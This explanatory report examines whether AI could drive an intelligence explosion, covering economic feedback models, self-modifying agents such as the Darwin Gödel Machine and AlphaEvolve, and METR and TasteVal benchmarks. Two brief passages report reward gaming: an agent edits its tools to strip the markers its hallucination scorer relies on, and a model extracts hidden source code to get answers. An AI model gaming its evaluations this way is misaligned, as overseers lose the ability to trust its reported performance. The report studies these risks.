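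In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested whether labour and compute are substitutes or complements in AI research. They fitted two models to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Labour and compute are substitutes in the baseline model, but complements in the model that accounts for the growing size of the most advanced AI systems. The conclusion therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest AI systems.

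If experiments do have to grow, more efficient software does not remove the bottleneck. Each experiment needs less compute, but companies can also train more powerful models with the same chips, and the experiments needed to improve those models grow in proportion. Chan and colleagues conclude that, as far as the limited data show, a software-only explosion would then be impossible.

Small experiments may be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Eth and Davidson also expected AI researchers to plan experiments more carefully, stop them as soon as the result was clear, and shift their effort to scaffolds and other work that needs little compute. But some important inventions bring large gains only at large scale. The Transformer's gains are fairly small when developers train it with little compute. Past researchers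 could also look for easy improvements at each new scale as their computing power grew, which researchers with a fixed supply of chips could not do. If progress depends on scale in these ways, historical estimates of *r* are too high for a software-only explosion.

Companies could do much to settle this. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and comparing their progress. A cheaper method would be to ask research managers how much more they could achieve with twice the staff, with twice the compute, and with both. The paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls those two researchers' earlier results inconclusive.

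Tasks that only people can do could create a similar ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better software. Greater efficiency provides more AI labour from the same chips, while greater capability reduces the share of research tasks that need a person. The tasks in this model are complements, so research keeps speeding up only if the human share keeps shrinking. Estimates of *r* that assume full automation leave out the period when people still do some of the tasks. The model itself omits the compute that experiments need.

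### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues also asked whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep AI progress accelerating without more staff or chips. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. Chan and colleagues regard it as necessary for a software-driven explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Past results suggest that raising the score by one point takes about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which would let developers reach the old score with correspondingly less compute. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so they assumed that 15% more efficiency takes about 15% more research effort. The feedback can therefore sustain itself if each one-point gain makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on reports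 of how much AI speeds up engineers, they estimate that the productivity gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think it has been rising.

This comparison is rough. Estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency range from about threefold to tenfold. If the gain is tenfold and everything else is unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7%, which AI would already have passed. But AI may also be making research effort grow faster than it used to, which would raise the threshold. AI is probably within a factor of about two of the threshold, but we can't tell from this calculation which side it is on.

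Without new staff or chips, progress would gradually slow just below the threshold and gradually speed up just above it, so crossing the threshold would not cause a visible jump. This fits Christiano's view that criticality is a poor sign of when takeoff begins.

The feedback could also pass the threshold and then weaken, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two equally expensive processes, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves. Christiano had described MIRI's account of takeoff as including an early stage similar to a growth spurt.

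Acceleration might also stay narrow, with AI improving rapidly at the well-defined optimisation problems that make AI more efficient but more slowly at most other work. The economy would then lag behind AI research. Christiano expected AI research and other uses of AI to advance at about the same time, but these equations don't require that.

### The time each round takes

The formula with *r* treats improvement as continuous, as if every discovery immediately made all the AI researchers better. In practice, somebody has to train the next model first, and Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more.

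Ord shows that if each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, capability can't reach infinity in a finite time, because only a limited number of rounds can happen before any given date and each adds a limited amount. Capability can still grow faster than any exponential. The results that do reach infinity depend on the length of the rounds shrinking towards zero. Ord's example is an AI that improves by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. In the common economic models, this would be the beginning of a hyperbola, but the pattern can continue for ever without reaching infinity.

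Companies could shorten each round of improvement. In Eth and Davidson's example, a company whose training became 30 times more efficient could make its training runs three times shorter and its models ten times larger in terms of compute. AI can also redesign its own scaffold in seconds. Ord doubts that such quick loops would get far while the model inside the scaffold stayed the same, and he thinks it's very unlikely that the loops that matter could become arbitrarily short.

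He finds it plausible that progress will be exponential at first, at a rate set by human researchers, and then faster than exponential as AI takes over their work and the rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth would settle into a new exponential at machine speed, and it would finally level off as AI approaches some limit. That limit might be the best that neural networks can do, or it might come much earlier, for instance from a lack of training data.

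Ord also warns against reading too much into measurements like those of Cunningham and colleagues. Whether growth would run to infinity depends on the whole process, so nobody can confirm or rule it out using data from a short period. He suggests that companies report how long their rounds take, especially for large training runs. The length of a round is easier to measure than *r* and directly affects how fast an explosion could go.

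### Forecasts from the models

A forecast of an intelligence explosion needs a date for full automation and an estimate of what happens afterwards. To estimate the date, Chan and colleagues extrapolate the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task they complete half the time, measured by how long it takes people. If the recent trend continues, by mid-2028 AI will complete half of the tasks that take people several months. If that were enough for full automation, they calculate that a tenfold speed-up would come near the end of 2029. They call the extrapolation tentative, and a system that completes half of such tasks might still leave important work to people.

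Christiano's suggestion that six months of fully automated research might achieve more than the nine years since the Transformer implies faster progress. At one doubling every 4.5 months, nine years is 24 doublings. These would fit into six months if the first took one month and *r* were about 1.35, a value well within the range of published estimates. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, as in Chan and colleagues' calculation, barely more than one would fit into six months. Christiano's estimate therefore requires both a high enough *r* and automated researchers that start out several times faster than today's companies.

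The data are also consistent with much slower progress. With an *r* of 0.5, the bottom of Eth and Davidson's range, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, the fourth would take three years.

### One system or many

In these equations, AI labour is a single total, which could come from one system or millions of copies, and from one company or ten. The value of *r* is therefore no evidence of whether one system or many will do the work.

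Automated research labour changes how an explosion is likely to begin. If AI takes over research a few tasks at a time, a sudden start needs a special cause, such as a jump in *b* or the automation of a last human task that was holding back all the others. There is also less reason to expect only one system to be past a threshold, because several companies can be making the same progress a few months apart.

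Acceleration could still turn a small lead into a large one. When software efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, a company three months behind has about 63% of the leader's efficiency. After three months in which both companies improve ten times as fast, a follower that is still three months behind has only about 1%. Ord counts this among the dangers of AI improving AI. The follower could keep up only if it learned the leader's methods much sooner than companies do now. Christiano's assumption that improvements will spread therefore becomes more important as progress speeds up.

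Ordinary research could also be dangerously fast without an explosion in the mathematical sense. Ord considers a case in which AI makes research ten times faster and the speed-up never grows. The progress curve keeps the shape it would have had with human researchers alone, but each year brings a decade of progress.

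## Experiments with AI systems that rewrite themselves

Nobody has built a seed AI, but researchers have built systems that edit part of their own design, test the result and continue from there. These systems are the closest existing match to the single-system picture, and how close they come depends mostly on which part they can edit.

### Scaffold, data, weights and successor

The easiest part for an AI system to change is its scaffold. An edit takes minutes and is simple to undo, but it doesn't change the model inside. A system can also change the data it learns from, as AlphaGo Zero did by playing games against itself. It can change its weights, though in practice only by further training. It can also change the code that trains its successor, as human developers do.

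These differences would hardly have mattered in a seed AI, with everything in its source code.

*A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) also sorts systems by how they search for improvements. Some use a fixed search procedure to look for better programs. Others modify the agent that does the searching, and a few modify the procedure that produces later modifications. The survey classifies a system as recursively self-improving if a change the system keeps affects how it makes the next one.

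### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a "Gödel machine", a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Such proofs are not feasible in practice. An extra tool might help one model and hinder another, and the only way to find out is to try it. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) therefore replaced proof with testing.

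Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and a simple scaffold. The scaffold has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. Each round then goes as follows:

1. A selection program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents that have high scores and few offspring, but any agent in the archive can be chosen.
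2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes one new feature, and writes that feature into its own code.
3. The modified agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the strongest agents go on to a total of 200.
4. Every agent that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

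The researchers ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks, SWE-bench (changes to open-source Python projects) and Polyglot (exercises in several programming languages). They also ran versions of the system with one element removed.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The starting agent makes every modification | 39.0% | 28.0% |
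| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The latest agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The third row shows how much self-modification mattered. In that run the agents still changed, but the original agent made all the changes, so no improvement could help produce the next. The run still achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 gained on Polyglot, though Zhang and colleagues found that its gains tapered off quickly. The remaining 11 and 10 points came from letting improved agents make the modifications. This recursive effect is real, but it accounts for less than half of the total gain on each benchmark.

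The archive of earlier versions mattered more. An agent that kept rewriting only its latest version gained 3 points on SWE-bench and nothing on Polyglot. Of these runs, this was the closest to one system rewriting itself. One bad edit made all the later ones harder. The full system could go back to another branch, and the ancestors of its best agent included two that scored worse than their parents.

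The successful edits were ordinary engineering. The agent learned to view a file by line numbers and to replace one passage without rewriting the whole file. It also began to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best. That last change uses more computing power per task, which may account for some of the gain. *Dalek* (2026), a paper on agent design, cites a comparison in which automatic improvement of scaffolds did not consistently beat giving the model more computation when both had the same budget.

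The model limited what the scaffold could achieve. When the researchers put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the starting scaffold, it scored 19.0% on SWE-bench, no better than the old model. In the evolved scaffold it scored 59.5%. High performance depended on both the model and the scaffold, and only people were improving the model. Evolved scaffolds also did not transfer equally well to other models. The one evolved on Polyglot, with OpenAI's o3-mini taking the tests, raised the scores of both Claude models by little more than a point.

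A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks, and Zhang and colleagues describe the cost of using the models as significant. The final agent was about as good as the best human-designed open-source agent, but worse than the best commercial ones. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the agent would have kept improving in a longer run.

They report no sign of malicious behaviour in the agents. But an unsigned course page, *Darwin Godel Machine*, describes an agent that gamed its score in an experiment on hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up. The scoring program relied on markers that the agent's tools inserted, and the agent edited the tools to stop inserting them. The more of itself a system can edit, the more likely it is to change something its score depends on. Researchers can prevent this by keeping the evaluation out of the system's reach, but then people still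 control what counts as an improvement.

### Editing the method of improvement

An agent that gets better at programming also gets better at editing its own code, so the Darwin Gödel Machine could get better at improving itself without being optimized for that directly. Getting better at a skill like writing poetry would not have this effect. The system also relied on a fixed, human-written procedure to turn test results into instructions for the next edit.

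Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, made that procedure editable. A hyperagent is one program that contains a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The researchers tested it on several kinds of task, including reading AI research papers to predict whether a conference had accepted them and writing the reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot.

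After 100 rounds, the hyperagents' score for predicting acceptance had risen from 0 to 0.71, compared with 0.63 for a reviewing agent that people had designed. Their score on the robot task had risen from 0.06 to 0.37. When the original meta agent had to make every modification, the scores were 0 for predicting acceptance and 0.21 on the robot task. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that the researchers had adapted to these tasks by hand scored 0.59 and 0.35, which was not significantly different, statistically, from the hyperagents' scores. The hyperagents had thus roughly matched human engineers at designing the improvement procedure.

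The first of these gains is less impressive than it looks. The starting agent scored 0 because its answers were in the wrong format, while random guesses in the right format would predict about half of the decisions correctly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that part of the early improvement came from learning to format the answers.

The researchers then tested directly whether the system had become better at making improvements. They took hyperagents that had developed on the first two tasks, froze their meta agents, and gave them 50 rounds to produce agents for the new task of grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The original meta agent typically achieved no improvement, while the experienced ones achieved a lot. In a further comparison, nearly all of this benefit came from the meta agent rather than the task agent that came with it. Among other things, the hyperagents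 had given themselves a lasting memory and a way to track which changes had worked.

This is the best evidence so far that a system can improve its own ability to improve. But the starting agent for the mathematics task also scored 0 because of its format, so part of the experienced meta agents' advantage may come from having met this problem before. The experiment also changed only the scaffolds and kept the models frozen. People chose the tasks and scores, and in the main experiments a fixed program selected the parents. Zhang and colleagues say they have not shown improvement that accelerates itself or continues without limit.

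Other work has loosened some of these restrictions. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by how well its descendants perform. This is more useful than the agent's own score because an agent can be good at programming but poor at producing better programmers. In *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026), agents try several modifications of the same parent, read the resulting code and combine the parts that fit together, without using benchmark scores to decide what to keep. The system now makes a judgment that people or their tests made before, but this also removes the check on whether that judgment is good.

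An older result suggests that such loops need a capable enough model. In a 2024 system called STOP, which *Dalek* also describes, a program for improving other programs received its own code as input. The program's average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 and fell with weaker models. The level of ability at which the procedure starts to help resembles the threshold that MIRI's writers had in mind, but GPT-4 passed that level without any runaway improvement.

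### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve edits the code of other systems, including some that Google uses to train the models behind AlphaEvolve. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes how a person supplies a working program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluation function that scores any version automatically. Two Gemini models then propose edits. AlphaEvolve runs and scores each new version, stores the promising ones, and shows them to the models to build on. It also revises the instructions it gives its models, but people decide what problem to solve and what counts as success.

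The researchers applied it to four parts of Google's computing systems:

- **Data centres.** A new rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers 0.7% of Google's computing resources on average, which would otherwise sit idle.
- **Model training.** A better way of dividing up large matrix multiplications made one key operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.
- **Chip design.** AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in Google's AI chips. Other design software later found the same simplification independently.
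- **Running models.** It sped up the attention operation, a central part of the Transformer, by 32% in one configuration, and the steps before and after it by 15%.

The saving in training time creates a feedback loop, because Gemini helped to make later versions of Gemini faster to train, but the loop is weak. Based on the figures, the improved operation took up only about 5% of training time, so even making it instantaneous would have saved no more than that. Halving the training time would take 69 discoveries that each saved 1%. By comparison, if algorithmic efficiency triples each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, the field gains 1% about every three days.

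Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say the feedback loop takes months. They also suggest training future models to do on their own what AlphaEvolve does through long search. This would build AlphaEvolve's results into the models' weights and could strengthen the loop considerably.

The saving in labour was larger. AlphaEvolve took days to improve the matrix operation. The white paper says engineers would have needed several months, while the public announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), says weeks. A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. It had also taken two days to find better rules for what to keep in a cache, a small fast memory. Earlier work of this kind had taken people months.

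AlphaEvolve's searches depended on human work. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes the routine of researchers who used AlphaEvolve to design safety monitors. They built a test environment, ran a small search, worked out why the results did worse on new data than on the data AlphaEvolve had optimised for, fixed the environment, and started a larger search. They recommend the method for problems that come down to improving a number, but warn of a large overhead. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, describes many months of effort to find the constraints and scores that would lead the system to valid solutions.

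AlphaEvolve is a clear case of automated research labour because it does the trial and error inside a process that people design. People still decide what to measure, and that work becomes more important. Google now also offers AlphaEvolve to other companies, and Google DeepMind reports that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models.

### Agents that train other models

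Changing a scaffold does not change the model's own abilities, so experiments in which agents change the model's weights may be more important. Most of these experiments involve post-training, the further training that turns a text-predicting model into a useful assistant. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent a base model to improve. The agent may choose its data and methods, but it may not train on the test questions, alter the test program or substitute another model. Agents could successfully train a model for a particular purpose, but they did not match expert teams' general post-training.

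*Athanor* (2026) aims at the broader task. Its agent looks for a base model's weaknesses, runs training experiments at scale and revises its methods based on the results. The system supplies basic operations, such as starting a training job or testing a partly trained model, and the agent combines them in code it writes.

In both cases one model does the research and another receives the training. This would become a self-improving loop if the trained model then took over the research and did it better. The experiment described earlier, in which Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for Claude Opus 4.8, comes closer because Opus 4.8 was the more capable model. But there, too, people had produced the underlying abilities of the model being trained, and that model did not go on to train a third.

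This work resembles that of a human research team whose junior staff have been replaced by AI. It may still be the more dangerous route, because it changes the model's weights and the code that trains its successors, which the self-editing agents do not change.

### Companies founded to close the loop

Investors have put large sums into the idea. Jeff Dean, formerly chief scientist at Google DeepMind, founded Discovery Loop with three others in August 2026. In *Our Seed Round* (2026), Dean announced that the company had raised $1.2 billion and had a founding team of 43. The company says it has run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops, according to EconoTimes' *AI Startup Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026). This count of attempts does not show whether each loop made the next one more productive.

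*Mirendil raises $200M to build AI that improves AI* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mirendil, founded by two former Anthropic researchers, raised $200 million at a $1 billion valuation. The company plans to sell self-improving AI research to other organisations, which would spread the improvements instead of concentrating them.

*RSI赛道半年吸金超30亿美元* (2026), an overview from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, counted more than $3 billion invested over six months in companies pursuing recursive self-improvement. It noted that none had yet got a complete loop working. Recursive Superintelligence, worth nearly $4.7 billion, had published no results that outsiders could verify.

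### What would count as evidence for a single system

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) cites Yudkowsky's definition of seed AI, which is based on a system's growing capacity to improve rather than its performance on tasks. A higher benchmark score therefore doesn't show that a system meets the definition. Researchers would have to give the old and new versions the same starting program and computing power, then compare how much each improves the program. The mathematics test in *Hyperagents* makes this kind of comparison, and a stronger test would start with an agent that already works.

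The system would also have to improve its weights or training code, and keep doing so for several rounds, with each new model doing the next round's research. If the gains shrank each round while the supply of chips stayed fixed, this would be the kind of growth spurt that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Gains that held steady or grew would be evidence of a self-sustaining process.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who claims a system improves itself autonomously must specify where people are involved and how much. A system that needs engineers to rebuild its tests after every round is still part of a human research project, even if it writes all the code.

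All of this could also be true of a thousand cooperating agents or ten companies. Evidence for a single system would need to show that its improvements help it far more than they help anyone else. The results so far suggest that other systems benefit too. The scaffold that the Darwin Gödel Machine evolved on SWE-bench with an Anthropic model also raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini from 23% to 33%, and the researchers published the code. Christiano predicted in 2022 that the improvements AI finds would be shareable in this way.

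The absence of runaway self-improvement is much weaker evidence for his view. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its underlying model, so it could not have become a superintelligence whichever side was right. The account that Christiano attributed to MIRI also allows for self-improvement to stall early. A fairer test would let a leading model redesign and retrain itself repeatedly, but few organisations could afford that experiment, and MIRI's writers would consider it reckless.

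## Tests of how well AI does AI research

Researchers can test two of Christiano's claims without building an AI that rewrites itself. He expected AI to get better at AI research gradually, and he did not expect it to master AI research long before it mastered other things. Either claim could be true without the other, because AI could improve at research gradually and still master it long before other things, or it could acquire a whole range of abilities in one jump.

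In 2024 the evaluation organisation METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven machine learning problems that AI agents and human experts attempted under similar conditions. With two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher than the best agents, and with 32 hours in total they scored twice as high as the best agent.

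### Time horizons

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) bases a general measure of AI ability on task length. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the AI works on them. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays people with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An AI agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results. In simplified form, the agent's chance of completing a task that takes a person a time *t* is

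1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

Here *h* is the horizon, and *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 10 hours and *b* is 1, the agent should complete 80% of tasks that take a person 2.5 hours, 50% of 10-hour tasks and 20% of 40-hour tasks.

GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but its success on tasks near that length varied from task to task. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

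*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's newest horizons. In March 2025 the longest was about an hour. By November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025 they had doubled about every seven months (METR, 2026). At that pace, one hour in March 2025 would have grown to only about seven hours by November 2026.

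Progress has therefore accelerated, but so far it looks like a steeper trend rather than a break between one model and the next. A forecast by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, shows how hard it is to tell the two apart at the time. In January, when Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, she predicted that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for the next model, Opus 4.6, and by March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative. METR's November figure comes from different tasks, but it is close to her original 24 hours.

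The estimates for the strongest models are very uncertain. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The task set had 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only 5 of them and had estimated the rest. METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable. In March, METR (2026) also described fixing a curve-fitting mistake. The fix lowered some recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less.

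Cheating is another problem. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's horizon was much longer if attempts to cheat counted as successes rather than failures. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

These uncertainties make it hard to say exactly how fast horizons are growing. They cast less doubt on the broad claim that growth is gradual, because horizons rose from about an hour to more than a day through many intermediate models.

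### Why the tasks are mostly software

Most of METR's tasks are self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR specifies them fully so that neither agents nor people need to know an existing project. Each has a clear success criterion that a program can check, which is a great help when an evaluation involves about a thousand runs.

METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire, rather than someone who already knows the project, could do in two hours. Most jobs involve other people and have results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

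The writer Ramez Naam thinks many forecasters have ignored this. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with figures from inside two AI companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that difference may come from Naam's method, which estimates horizons from a general index of AI capability instead of measuring them on METR's tasks. But a horizon on well-specified tasks is still a poor guide to how long AI can work unaided on a company's research.

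### Trials with experienced developers

In 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced open-source developers worked on 246 real tasks in large projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly allowed or prohibited the use of AI. The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. They actually took 19% longer when they could use AI.

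The AI of early 2025 could already complete many isolated programming tasks, but that did not make it useful to experts working on their own code. The developers also misjudged their own speed, which is a reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how much AI helps them.

METR began a larger follow-up later that year. The returning developers now took about 18% less time with AI and the new recruits about 4% less, though both results were consistent with no effect. Those figures probably understate the benefit, because the developers who expected the most from AI were the least willing to work without it. Some declined to take part, and others held back tasks they did not want to risk having to do without AI. By the time of METR's February progress report (METR, 2026), developers were also running several agents at once, which makes it hard to measure how long any one task took.

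A newer study design lets every participant use AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud asked every participant to speed up the same script, which further trains a model. They randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot covered only one task, whose result is easy to measure by timing the script. It cannot show how much faster either group was than people without AI, but it suggests that newer models keep adding to what people can do, as Christiano expected of AI that works alongside human researchers.

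### TasteVal

The developer trials measured coding with AI. Researchers must also decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, an ability they often call research taste. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tried to measure this separately from coding ability.

Their benchmark has eight open-ended tasks in AI research, including choosing training data, training small language models and defending models against hostile prompts. They keep the tasks secret, but they published an example that is not in the benchmark. In it, the researcher gets about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages and must choose the 500 million that will best train a small model to predict good text.

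The model under test may only describe an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on one specialised chip and reports the result. The model keeps designing experiments this way until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. It sees its score on one set of data, but its final score comes from another set that it never sees.

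Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, including people who had recently worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task, with the same coding agent and limits. Before starting, they could spend 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the field. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. The best human attempt at each task became the standard for comparison.

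Claude Opus 5.5 was the best of the 20 models tested, and 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert. If the expert needs 40 hours of chip time to reach a certain score and a model needs 20, the model counts as twice as efficient. The 2.3 is an average of such ratios, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. It compares the computing power needed for experiments, not the quality of results or the speed of a whole research project, and it leaves out the computing power that the model used to think.

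Opus 5.5 was also much cheaper. An average run cost $282, while an expert's attempt cost $9,123, enough to pay for about 32 runs.

### A break in one trend but not the other

GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03 on the same scale. The efficiency of the best models doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every 3 months since. This looks like the sudden change that Christiano did not expect. However, the quality of the models' final results has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant break.

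Efficiency and final scores can grow at different rates because later improvements take more computing power than early ones. Suppose that every doubling of chip time adds 0.1 to a score, and that an expert reaches 0.8 after 10 hours, 0.9 after 20 and 1.0 after 40. A model that always scores 0.1 more than the expert reaches 1.0 after 20 hours, so it is twice as efficient, but its final score is only 10% higher. A model that always scores 0.2 more is four times as efficient, with a final score 20% higher. If final scores grow by a constant percentage, each new model adds more points than the last, and in this example efficiency grows faster and faster without any jump in the quality of the work.

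Jaffe and Sherburn do not offer this explanation, and developers may also have changed their training methods in December 2025. But the example shows how gradual gains in skill could rapidly change the pace of research. That would fit Christiano's forecast of continuous but quick acceleration, and it would leave people less time to react than they would expect from the scores alone.

Jaffe and Sherburn also measured how well models predict an experiment's result before anyone runs it, by asking them to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The models' average error has fallen fairly steadily since GPT-4 Turbo, and is now about halfway between the error of guessing the previous score again and the lowest error that random variation allows. On the current trend, models would close 90% of that distance only in late 2030. This skill may matter a great deal, but progress in it has not been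 especially fast.

The efficiency trend could still matter greatly for an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues had estimated that AI's feedback on AI research was too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, but they left out gains in research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn added those gains, in calculations they call naive extrapolations. Since December 2025, models have become about 16% more efficient on TasteVal for each point gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index. If AI directed every experiment and no research money went to people, this trend would make acceleration self-sustaining under most of Cunningham and colleagues' assumptions about the value of better researchers. If a third of the money still went to people, it would do so only under the more favourable assumptions, and not at all once experiments took more than about 30% of spending.

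### What TasteVal leaves out

TasteVal gives models and human experts the same coding agent, so a model can't do well just by writing better programs. This also means that the benchmark does not test whether a model could carry out the whole project. To see how much using a separate coding agent matters, Jaffe and Sherburn had Claude Opus 4.8 write the code itself as well. Its efficiency was 0.80 times the experts' standard, about the same as the 0.84 it achieved with the coding agent. They did not repeat the comparison for the human experts, who may have lost more by being unable to write and inspect their own code.

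All the tasks need only one chip and have a quick, reliable score. When the researchers hid the scoring method in a further test on four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop was statistically significant with so few tasks, and the human experts had worked with the score visible. But two quite different models each lost more than half their efficiency, which suggests that the quick, reliable score had helped them considerably.

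The models also had weaknesses that their scores do not show. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation.

Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Many combined existing methods or changed part of one, but none contained an important component that was new to the research literature, and neither did the human submissions. Models can therefore beat experts on this benchmark by combining and adjusting known methods. The result doesn't show that people are more inventive, since forty hours on a single chip may be too little for a major invention.

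### What a smooth average can hide

Time horizons and TasteVal scores are averages over many attempts, and an average can rise smoothly while a single skill appears abruptly. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, and a model fails five of them because it lacks one skill. If the next model has that skill, its score rises by five percentage points, which looks like ordinary progress.

Choosing what to study might be the only part of a research project for which the company still needs people. If that choice is a twentieth of the work and AI does everything else, the project runs at most 20 times as fast as with people alone. When AI learns to choose well, that limit disappears, though the average score in a broad test may hardly change. Smooth benchmark trends are therefore good evidence against a sudden rise in most research skills at once, which Soares's comparison with human evolution would suggest,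 but much weaker evidence against a sudden speedup when AI gains the last missing skill.

That skill may plausibly be choosing what to study. TasteVal does not test this, because every task begins with a problem that someone else chose. Three other tests come closer to measuring it.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, while the researchers would have agreed with one another an estimated 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, scores normally vary by about five points either way by chance, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing, which would score 50%.

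*IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 proposals from AI agents with the papers people published in four research areas in 2026. The agents fell well short of the human communities. They were better at finding the general directions a community was working on than at turning them into the concrete approaches it went on to pursue. But both tests reward agreement with people, so an excellent idea that no human researcher shared would count against a model.

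METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers judged the designs. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the researchers considered none of them useful. They still rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this work, whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". This kind of judgment seems to be improving too, but the ratings are too coarse to show whether the improvement is smooth. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check work to remain difficult to establish.

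### Mathematics and AI research

By late 2026 AI had surpassed people by a wider margin in mathematics than any of these tests show for AI research. In July the mathematician Terence Tao published *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, about an example from Claude Fable that disproves this long-standing algebra conjecture in three or more dimensions. In October OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, according to OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

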